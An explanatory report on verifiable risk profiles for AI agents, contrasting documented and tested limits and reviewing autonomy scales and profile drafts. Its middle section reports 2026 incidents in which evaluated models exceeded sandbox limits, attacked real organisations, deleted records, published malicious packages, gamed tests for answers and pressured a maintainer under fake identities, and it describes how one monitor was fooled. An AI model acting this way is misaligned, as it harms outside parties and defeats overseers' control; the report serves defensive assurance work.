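# Verifiable risk profiles for AI agents: architectural invariants and tests of controls

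## What is a risk profile for an AI agent?

A risk profile for an AI agent is a claim about how dangerous the agent is where it runs. It usually classes the agent as, for example, low, medium or high risk, based on certain limits: what the agent may do, how far it can act without a person, and what contains it if something goes wrong. Organisations use these profiles to decide which agents to approve and how closely to watch them. A profile can go out of date as the system changes, and it can be wrong from the first day if its limits are documented but not enforced.

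### From a model to a deployment

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot send an email or change a database record. An agent is a system in which such a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, which are software that searches files, runs code, updates records and so on. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it a list of available tools. To use one, the model outputs a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the tool and fills in the details, such as "add note", a case number and the wording of the note. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next, and the cycle repeats. The harness also keeps the record of the task because a model does not inherently retain what happened two steps earlier, as Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* explains.

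The AI software company Modular writes in its handbook that "a request isn't an execution". A harness between the model's output and the action can check a request and block it before it is executed. Whether it does depends on how somebody built and configured it.

An agent's tools need permission to reach a payment system or a mailbox. The agent gets this permission through a credential, which is a secret key or token that identifies the software and carries certain rights. The payment system has no access to the agent's instructions. It checks the credential and allows any action the credential covers.

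Prompt injection works because a model receives both its instructions and its working material as text. An attacker who can get text to the model can hide instructions in it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, gives the example of a phishing email whose wording leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker needs no password because the agent already has the necessary access.

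The same model can be low-risk in one deployment and high-risk in another. In their working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) therefore attach a profile to a deployment rather than to a product or model. A deployment is one running configuration of model, harness, tools, credentials, environment and accountable owner. If an agent runs in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with read-only credentials, a successful prompt injection produces a wrong answer on somebody's screen. The same injection might release a payment if the agent has production credentials.

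The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because every action ran under the trusted agent's identity. An assessor who looked only at the model or only at the minor tool would have found little to worry about.

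### Stated and demonstrated constraints

Hsu and colleagues sketch an agent that handles payment exceptions at a bank. A payment exception is a payment that the bank's systems could not process automatically, perhaps because the name and account number do not match. The agent may read records, analyse what went wrong, draft a correction and write internal notes, but it may not move funds or contact customers. A person approves each material action, which for this agent mostly means changes to the bank's own records.

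It sounds like a modest piece of automation. For the description to be true, though, quite a lot has to be true of the running system:

- None of the credentials within the agent's reach carries the right to release or alter a payment. That includes rights it picks up from a shared service account.
- None of its tools moves money or sends messages outside the bank, and it has no general-purpose tool, such as a command line or a web browser, that could do either by another route.
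- An internal note is only a note. If a change to a case record automatically emails the customer or puts the payment back in the queue, then permission to write internally includes the two things the profile forbids.
- The harness holds every material action until a person approves it, and then runs exactly what that person saw. Somebody has defined "material" in software, and the agent cannot approve its own requests.
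- No other agent or automated process will move funds or write to customers on this agent's say-so.
- The configuration now running is the one that the profile describes.

Any of these could be false even if the profile's wording stayed the same. None of them concerns how well the model behaves, so a model with a credential that can release payments does not fit the description, even if it behaves very well.

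A stated constraint is a limit that an organisation asserts in a policy, prompt, label or setting without evidence that it holds. A demonstrated constraint is one that somebody has shown to hold in the running deployment, by inspecting the deployment and running tests that could have failed. For the bank, "the agent may not move funds" is a stated constraint while it rests only on the policy document. It becomes a demonstrated one when, for example, an engineer has listed the rights on each credential, attempted a test payment through every route open to the agent, and seen each attempt fail. Until then, the bank may have set everything up correctly, but nobody relying on the profile can tell. Hsu and colleagues give an example of a stated constraint that does not hold, in which a policy specifies read-only access for an agent whose credential can write.

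Limits written into prompts deserve particular suspicion. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a paper on capping the resources that agents consume, treats a budget in the prompt as best-effort, because agents may ignore or exceed it. Its stricter alternative is a monitor outside the model that counts consumption after each action and halts the run once the agent breaches the limit, whatever the model outputs. A demonstrated constraint is often narrower than the policy's wording, and this one can be too. The monitor can count the text used by a model call only after the call has finished, so it can stop the next call but not the one that exceeds the limit.

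Written instructions are still useful. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) distinguishes three uses of a constraint: guiding the model, binding the system through some mechanism, and providing a criterion for independent checking. The bank can put "Do not contact customers" in the prompt, which probably makes attempts rarer. It can also leave out every tool that sends external messages, and a tester can then try to send one. If the bank has only written the instruction, its profile is misleading if it describes the constraint as enforced and tested.

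A risk profile is nominal if its risk class could stay the same when the limits behind it are absent. For example, somebody might replace an agent's read-only credential with one that can release payments, and change nothing else. If the process that produced the risk class could still produce the same class, the profile is nominal. It may still be correct, but only by luck or through the diligence of people whose work it does not record.

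### How organisations assign profiles today

Many schemes begin with autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and sorts agents by the role left to the user. To compare these roles, the paper keeps the model, tools and environment fixed and uses the same request throughout, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

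| Level | User's role | How the work goes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the research; the agent suggests search queries and summarises on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide the tasks; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
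| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a login or wants sign-off on a consequential step |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop |

The payment-exceptions agent sits closest to L4. (Hsu and colleagues use a different scale, on which the same agent is T2, so the numbers do not carry over from one scheme to the other.)

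Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Even a very capable agent can be designed to ask permission at every step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends heavily on tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. We can therefore infer little about an agent's danger from its autonomy level alone. Feng and colleagues concede that, at the top of their scale, L4 and L5 agents carry similar risks if the L4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what the L5 agent does unaided. A level also describes a design, so someone still has to establish that the deployed agent matches it. Feng and colleagues propose third-party certificates for this.

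In practice, the levels tend to come from documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assigned them to 30 widely used products from public information, without experimental testing. That was a reasonable method for a survey, but one product can span most of the scale, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy its level into a profile. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run at L1 to L3 while a business is designing them and at L5 once they are deployed with automatic triggers. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, so there was little to use in place of testing.

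*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes the non-profit Responsible AI Institute's procedure for turning autonomy and other properties into a risk tier. The user selects one of Feng's autonomy levels and then scores the system from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including action authority, reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius", the scale of potential harm. A single 3, or an autonomy level of L5, puts the system in the high tier, and otherwise a single 2 puts it in the medium tier. The framework also averages the scores, but under its published rules the average never changes the tier, because it cannot reach the medium threshold of 1.5 without at least one 2 or 3, which already puts the system in the medium or high tier.

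Letting the worst score decide the tier is sound, because harmless properties should not cancel out a dangerous one. But one mistaken answer can then change the tier, and the user selects every answer. The procedure does not require anyone to open the credential settings or run the agent. Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring and static assessment among the framework's limitations.

An agent's score can understate its powers, as one of the paper's worked examples shows. The paper gives transaction agents, which execute purchases, payments and claims, a 1 for action authority, but its rubric defines 1 as "read-only or advisory" and gives full authority to execute transactions a 3. A score of 3 would make the agent high-risk instead of medium-risk. The scores are illustrative, and the paper adds that extra capabilities would easily raise the tier. But if the 1 is a mistake, it is the kind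 that a questionnaire cannot catch.

The bank's agent is open to the same problem. An assessor working from the policy would give it a 2 for action authority, since it creates and modifies content. An assessor who looked at the credential and found that it could release payments would give it a 3. Data sensitivity might put the agent in the high tier anyway, depending on whether the assessor judges payment records to be confidential or regulated data. The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* describes the tier as "grounded in what the system actually does", but that holds only if the assessor has examined the system. The institute does seem to regard classification as only part of the job, since the finance programme it launched in June aims to help banks verify autonomous systems as well as classify them (Responsible AI Institute, 2026).

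### What a wrong "low risk" label does

Organisations use a system's risk class to decide how much work to put into managing its risk, so a wrong class can lead to the wrong controls. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* requires the owner of a low-risk system to complete a self-deployment checklist, make users aware of good practice and keep reassessing the system's scope. Regular monitoring and accuracy testing begin at the moderate tier. Human oversight, an annual review and a tested kill switch are required only at the high tier. A data risk assessment is compulsory for all high-risk systems and for third-party systems at any tier. TrustX is similar and reserves third-party validation for its top tier.

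A deployment wrongly labelled low-risk skips the checks that would have exposed the mistake. If the bank's agent holds a credential that can release payments, but its profile puts it in the lowest risk class, the bank will most likely discover the error through an incident. Wrongly labelling a deployment high-risk creates a lot of unnecessary work, but people tend to correct this error because the extra scrutiny gives them a chance to notice that the agent can do very little.

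The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This gives a team that wants to deploy an agent an incentive to understate the risk, because a "low risk" label gets the project approved. Hsu and colleagues list the incentive for institutions and vendors to choose favourable classifications as a limitation of their own proposal.

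Hsu and colleagues cite one bank, BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents. No bank will run a full set of adversarial tests on every agent at that scale, so some sorting has to come before testing. The facts that most often separate a low class from a high one, such as which rights a credential carries, can be fairly easy to look up, at least where the bank has kept track of its credentials. Where evidence is missing, the bank need not default to the convenient class. Hsu and colleagues would treat claims without evidence as "unprofiled", which obliges the owner to fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or sign for the risk.

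## What happens when a stated limit is not there?

For about six months in 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran tests in which its prompts told some of its AI models that they had no internet access. The company believed this simple limit was in place, but the models did have access.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve secret information, the flag. Developers run them before release to learn how capable a model could be as an attacker, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block such work. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the fault to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet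 access, but the machines had a live connection that neither company knew about.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents, and this search uncovered the fault. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents across six runs. In each, a model had got into the real systems of a different organisation. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

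The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, when it found a set that its first search had missed. This set revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) therefore counts four incidents and seven runs. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, a range far wider than its cybersecurity tests, and found no other case as severe.

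| Model | Runs | What it did outside the test | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Got into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
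| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and reached a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Got into an unrelated company's system | The model identified the company as real and stopped |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular stopped any of these runs. Incidents were also so rare that waiting for one was a poor way to find the fault. Someone could have found the open connection before the first run started.

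### What the models did with the false statement

In July, Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models believing the prompt. Exercises like these often include realistic details, so a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence that a model has left the simulation. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", blaming the set-up more than the models' tendencies.

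By the end of August, Anthropic had added two faults in the models themselves, which it now calls biased reasoning and recklessness. In September it also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own statements about them.

Much of the evidence for the new explanation comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of tool output from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly reached that conclusion at only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run with altered evidence, starting just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package. With signs of a real system, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead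 about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, but in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to publish.

Replays are imperfect evidence because each one starts partway through a run that has already gone wrong, and in the longer ones another model simulates the replies from outside systems. Still, they make it unlikely that the false statement explains everything.

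Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real and attacked it anyway, because it assumed that a system it could reach from the exercise network must be part of the exercise. In effect, the model treated the open connection as permission. When Anthropic replayed this run, adding proof that the company was a real business made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate at which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

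The early version of Opus 4.6 encountered a second missing control. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, it tried to abort the task, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. The internal research model also lost its target, when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. Anthropic replayed that run with a working exit and a promise of no penalty, and the model took the exit every time within four turns of losing the target.

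Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The revised explanation matters mostly for choosing a remedy. If false information were the whole problem, an accurate prompt would solve it, and in July Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would likely have kept Claude off the internet. Its later experiments are less encouraging. A reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the model's input, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The real run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction in the opening prompt would have ended up much further back. Such an instruction might still do better than those figures suggest, because the model would read it before it had started to go wrong, but relying on it would be rash.

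### What Anthropic changed

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

- **Isolation.** The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and evaluators verify this configuration before every evaluation.
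- **Trial escapes.** Before the runs begin, the model under test tries to get out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and with the internet disconnected. Evaluators also confirm that the challenge has a solution.
- **Scope.** The prompt lists the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, and phrases the limits as instructions.
- **Monitoring.** A monitor that has the exercise's scope follows each run as it happens. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

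Anthropic's example of a good limit is "You should not access the internet", which applies whether or not a connection exists. The alternative, "You do not have internet access", is a claim about the environment. If that claim is false, the model has no instruction for the situation it is actually in, and it has a ready-made reason to explain away evidence that it has access. The better wording is still only a stated constraint, so somebody has to check the connection separately.

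Of the four practices, checking the configuration is the one that would have caught this fault, and it probably takes the least work. It has to happen before every evaluation because misconfigurations are fairly common. When Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations in its own sandboxes, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

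The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain because the same partner built all the environments. That description is fair but incomplete, since Anthropic could have tested the connection too.

Adding layers helps only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, and its new live monitors reliably did. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted a false claim in the model's reasoning, carried over from the prompt, that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed from the transcript, it flagged about 50%.

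### A boundary that existed and failed

In OpenAI's accident, the boundary existed, but models got through it. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws, in sandboxes with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated. Models could install software packages only through an internal service, which fetched them from outside. The models found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

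According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The technical report suggests why that was not enough. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got out through the package service. A tester who had tried only the direct route would have seen the same block and might well have approved the sandbox.

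One warning had come in late May, when an internal team observed disallowed internet access. Another came on 27 June, when a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. In early July OpenAI took the compromised package service offline and blocked the routes it had identified, but this did not show that there were no others. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

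OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own models until four days after Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July.

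OpenAI bases its remedies on the assumption that any one barrier can fail. It is building its network controls so that a single compromised component does not give access to the internet, and it is using its own models to attack those controls continuously. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a similar rule had covered the June alert, the default would have been to pause the activity.

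### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left them with internet access, partly so they could download the tools they needed. The model developers' misuse filters were also deliberately off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

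In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. It has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

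No agent escaped the sandbox, which kept the agents away from AISI's other systems as intended. It was not built to protect other people on the internet. The limit that failed was on behaviour, roughly that agents could use the internet for the exercise but should leave other people alone. AISI had not given the agents that instruction, because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed it. No technical control enforced the limit either. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

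AISI is now building finer network controls into these exercises, like those it already used in all its other evaluations. Staff will have to justify internet access each time. AISI is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

All three organisations' accounts include tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. Two of Anthropic's models looked elsewhere after losing their targets. At OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had set up. Some of AISI's agents had a faulty prompt that made the challenge look impossible within its scope, although others misbehaved with correct instructions. It is sensible to make sure that evaluation tasks have solutions, but a deployed agent will meet impossible tasks when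 a file is missing or a system is down, so a test of its limits should include some.

### Which checks would have found these faults?

Suppose somebody had opened a command line inside each sandbox and tried to load an outside web page.

In Anthropic's case the page should have loaded, and the tester would have found within minutes that the control was absent. Reading the documents would not have revealed this, because the prompt matched both companies' understanding of the set-up. Somebody had to try the forbidden action or inspect the live network settings.

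In OpenAI's case the direct connection would have failed, and the tester would have learned only that this route was blocked. The control was present but too weak. Discovering that weakness takes a sustained attack on the sandbox and every service it can reach, by people or models at least as capable as the agent. Even a long attack may miss a flaw that nobody knows about yet, which is the best argument for a second barrier behind the first. OpenAI also concludes that checking a security guarantee once is not enough, because later changes can break it without anyone noticing.

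In AISI's case the page would have loaded, as AISI intended. Testing the sandbox would not have exposed the problem, because the sandbox did not cover the harmful action. The useful check here is to list, before any test, the harms the agent could cause and the control that stops each one. That list would have shown no control for "an agent deceives a member of the public".

The bank's payment-exceptions agent could have all of these faults at once. A test payment would reveal a credential with too many rights. The approval step might stop ordinary requests but fail against an agent that keeps looking for another route, and it would take a determined attack to discover this. A changed case record can also trigger an automatic email, which is harder to catch because an engineer checking the agent's tools would find none for sending messages. The bank has to write the limit as an outcome, "no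 customer receives a message", and then trace everything the agent can do that might result in a customer receiving one.

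## What must a profile say before it can be tested?

A "medium risk" label doesn't specify a limit that anyone could check. Suppose a bank gives this label to its payment-exceptions agent, and six months later the agent sends money to the wrong account. The accident doesn't prove the label wrong, because medium-risk systems have accidents too, and six months without an accident wouldn't have proved it right. If the bank used the framework by Liu and colleagues, a reviewer could still argue that one of the scores behind the label should have been a 3 instead of a 2.

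Suppose the profile includes the sentence "no credential within the agent's reach can release a payment". A single such credential would make the sentence false, and an engineer can look for one before the agent starts work. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, argues for claims of this kind in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the international Financial Stability Board. It wants assurance to cover a defined context, defined actions and a defined set of controls, instead of one unbounded claim that a system is "safe".

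### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues have drafted a standard form for such a claim, the Agent Reliability Profile. For a deployment D, the scope of the claim is:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier. O is the operational design domain, meaning the setting in which the agent is supposed to work. A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action that the agent may and may not take, and C is the control envelope, the set of controls around it. The issued profile adds four things:

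P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, with a record of where it came from. F is the set of floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions. V covers how long the profile stays valid and which changes void it, and I identifies the issuer, the deployment and the method.

Neither formula contains a risk class. A bank that wants one has to add a rule, for example that an agent at T2 or below is medium-risk if it cannot move funds, contact customers or change access rights. Whether an agent meets the rule's conditions is a question of fact, even if people disagree about whether the rule is strict enough.

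The autonomy tiers depend on what the agent does and on what happens when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | When it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests; a person does the task | Does not arise, since the person is doing the work |
| T1 | Helps with single actions; a person starts each one | The person carries on |
| T2 | Works through a multi-step task; a person approves every material action and sees what it will affect | The person carries on |
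| T3 | Handles the whole task; asks for help when uncertain or when a defined hazard appears | A person takes over after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time; software blocks anything outside its limits | The system enters a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards |
| U | Unprofiled: nobody has specified its limits or its fallback | Undefined |

If the approval logs show people accepting everything by reflex, a T2 claim is false, and Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings. The tiers do not rank agents by danger, since a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on a person who has stopped paying attention.

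The domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance and expect institutions to add more. Their list treats repairing payment exceptions and triaging screening alerts as separate uses. A domain claim is false if the agent keeps working outside its domain instead of stopping, refusing or escalating. For example, the claim would be false if the bank's agent found a payment stopped by sanctions screening and drafted a change to the payee's name that would let the payment through, even if the new spelling was correct.

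### What the agent may do

The twelve action classes run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest, but the order also reflects consequences, so a card block in A8 may be easier to undo than a customer email in A7. The last column shows how Hsu and colleagues treat the payment-exceptions agent.

| Class | Example | Can somebody undo it? | Payment-exceptions agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Search case files | Nothing to undo | Permitted |
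| A2 Analyse | Reconcile figures | Nothing to undo | Permitted |
| A3 Draft for a person | Draft an email | Fully | Permitted |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome for a case | Fully | Unlisted |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Yes | Permitted |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly | Unlisted |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty | Prohibited |
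| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partly | Unlisted |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No | Prohibited |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect | Unlisted |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it adds further risk | Unlisted |
| A12 Delegate | Create a sub-agent | Amplifies other risks | Unlisted |

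An action claim is false if the agent's access rights permit any class of action outside A⁺, even if the agent has never used those rights. This rule also covers the six unlisted classes. For example, a credential that could alter permissions (A11) would make the claim false even though A11 is not on the prohibited list.

The prohibited list is still useful because an institution can set a stricter condition for the items on it. In another of Hsu and colleagues' examples, an agent that triages financial-crime alerts fails if it tries to make a regulatory filing or contact a customer, even if something blocks the attempt.

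Agents working together can do things that none of them can do alone. For example, one might retrieve the data, another build the transaction and a third submit it. The profile of a multi-agent system therefore has to list such combined actions, and testers have to test the system as a whole.

### What contains it

The catalogue of controls has 55 entries in six layers:

- **Model:** writing out a plan before acting, flagging irreversible steps, refusing work outside the scope.
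- **Tools:** credentials with the fewest rights the task needs, caps on transactions, leaving dangerous tools out altogether.
- **Harness:** approval gates, a log of every tool call, limits on steps and spending, a tested kill switch.
- **Environment:** sandboxes, network restrictions, rollback of changes.
- **Between agents:** rules on delegation, separate credentials, limits on how far a failure can spread.
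- **Control plane:** registration, version records and staged rollout for agents built on a shared platform.

A control claim is false if a named control appears in the documents but not in the running configuration. This criterion would catch the open internet connection in Anthropic's evaluations but not OpenAI's package service, which was present but failed. The draft's test plan goes further and includes hostile inputs, tool failures and attempts to induce prohibited actions.

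The controls in the catalogue vary widely in strength. A profile could list all nine model-layer controls, such as a hardened system prompt or a policy of refusing certain requests, and still include nothing outside the model that stops an action.

An agent built on a shared platform inherits some of the platform's controls. Hsu and colleagues would give the platform its own profile, which limits what every agent there can do. A single session that exceeds that limit voids the platform's profile and the profile of every agent that relies on it.

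### Floors, exclusions and sources

If an agent fails a floor, nobody may issue its profile, however well it did on average. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe an anti-money-laundering agent they ran in shadow mode, alongside the real work, at a Vietnamese bank. It processed 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the Vietnamese accents. Its average looks respectable, but the bank is legally liable for a missed match. The agent would have failed a floor of "no missed sanctions matches".

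*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) supports the same approach. It tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A single success rate also doesn't show whether an agent behaves consistently or how bad its errors are.

The draft leaves some of its minimum thresholds unspecified. Both of its fully worked examples require the agent to detect the edge of its domain at a rate "above the mandatory threshold", but neither gives a number. Hsu and colleagues do want institutions to set minimum thresholds before the test runs. Otherwise, someone could choose a threshold that the agent has already passed.

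The out-of-scope statement lists what the claim does not cover. For the financial-crime agent, the claim covers two patterns of suspicious transactions in retail banking. The exclusions include trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, other jurisdictions and any looser set of controls. Hsu and colleagues note that this statement is longer than the claim. The statement makes it harder for a sales team or a hurried manager to treat a narrow result as a general one.

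The profile also records the source of each important entry, which may be a measurement, a check against the deployed configuration, a signed document or a named owner's assurance. Without any of these, the profile marks the evidence as absent.

### The payment-exceptions agent as a claim

Hsu and colleagues supply the tier, domain and action classes for this agent. With some plausible controls added, the claim might read:

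> This deployment works reliably at tier T2 on payment exceptions at this bank. It reads, analyses, drafts and writes internal notes. It cannot move funds or contact anyone outside the bank. Its access to payment records is read-only. The harness holds each material action until a person approves it, and logs every tool call.

Its floors could be that the agent never attempts to release a payment or contact a customer, and that it stops at every sanctions or fraud case in the test set. The out-of-scope statement would exclude those cases and the bank's operations in other countries.

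Part of its record of sources might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Access to payment records | Read-only | Signed policy |
| Access to payment records | Read and write | Credential settings |
| Tools for external messages | None | Deployed tool list |
| Approval gate | Present | Owner's statement |
| Quality of approvals | No entry | Absent |

The first two rows conflict. Without the source column, an assessor would probably have copied "read-only" from the policy and moved on.

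The meaning of the conflict depends on what the credential can write. If it can only add a note to a payment record, the action is A5 and the policy is badly worded. If it can change the amount or the payee, the agent can do something its claim rules out. An engineer can check by trying to change the amount on a test payment with the credential. If the payment system accepts the change, the claim is false. If the system rejects it, another control is probably blocking it, and the profile should name that control.

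At the lowest level of assurance, where nobody runs the agent, the draft lets the owner either resolve a conflict or accept it and sign. If the credential can alter payments, accepting this conflict would make little sense, because the bank would be issuing a claim that its own evidence contradicts. The bank should either replace the credential or rewrite the claim and classify the agent again.

Not every formal scheme would reveal this conflict. Tuan and Sanyal define a similar "operational envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, domain, safety properties, regulations and autonomy level. The safety properties are a useful addition because they must hold at every step. For instance, a compliance agent must never tell a customer that it has reported them, and one such message in the record disproves the claim. But the permitted actions come from the authority that the organisation assigns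 to the agent's role, and none of the five parts describes the credential, so the envelope would be the same whether or not the credential allowed writing.

### Scoring an inventory

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) adapts the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to AI agents. It lists an agent's tools, credentials, memory, data sources, approval rules and logs. A formula then produces a risk score out of 100 from six inputs: autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, how long memory persists, and weak governance.

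Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents. The mean score was 53.5, and AutoGPT had the highest, at 71.0. Only one agent was in the "High" band, although seven combined high autonomy with high-risk tools, a combination they single out for priority review. A reviewer who relied on the bands alone would overlook most of those seven.

The inventory also produces an auditability score, which estimates whether investigators could reconstruct an incident from the logs and other records. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. These low scores matter for any profile, because testing a claim that people review each action requires a record of those reviews.

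Dutta and Moharir report that their inventory reveals 100% of the risk categories they modelled, against 10.5% for an ordinary software inventory. This mostly shows that they included the fields their categories need. They also made 33 changes to the inventory itself, such as adding a tool or removing an approval gate, and their software detected every one. But if somebody gives the bank's agent a stronger credential without updating the inventory, the software cannot detect the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

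### Classes that add obligations

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's class from its permissions. Its profiles, Low, Medium, High and Very High, are ordered by how much protection surrounds the agent. A Low agent needs basic logs, while a High agent also needs a record of each step and human approval for writes and external actions. Moving an agent to a higher profile adds obligations but never gives it access to new tools or data. The user's role, the agent's configuration and the data rules must all allow that access.

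The algebra covers what happens when two sets of rules apply at once, as when one agent calls another. Let p be the profile, T the set of available tools (not the autonomy tier), B the budget, h whether a person must approve, and E the records to keep. Leaving out two further components, for memory and for saving usable output, the combination is:

(p₁, T₁, B₁, h₁, E₁) ⊗ (p₂, T₂, B₂, h₂, E₂) = (p₁ ⊔ p₂, T₁ ∩ T₂, min(B₁, B₂), h₁ ∨ h₂, E₁ ∪ E₂)

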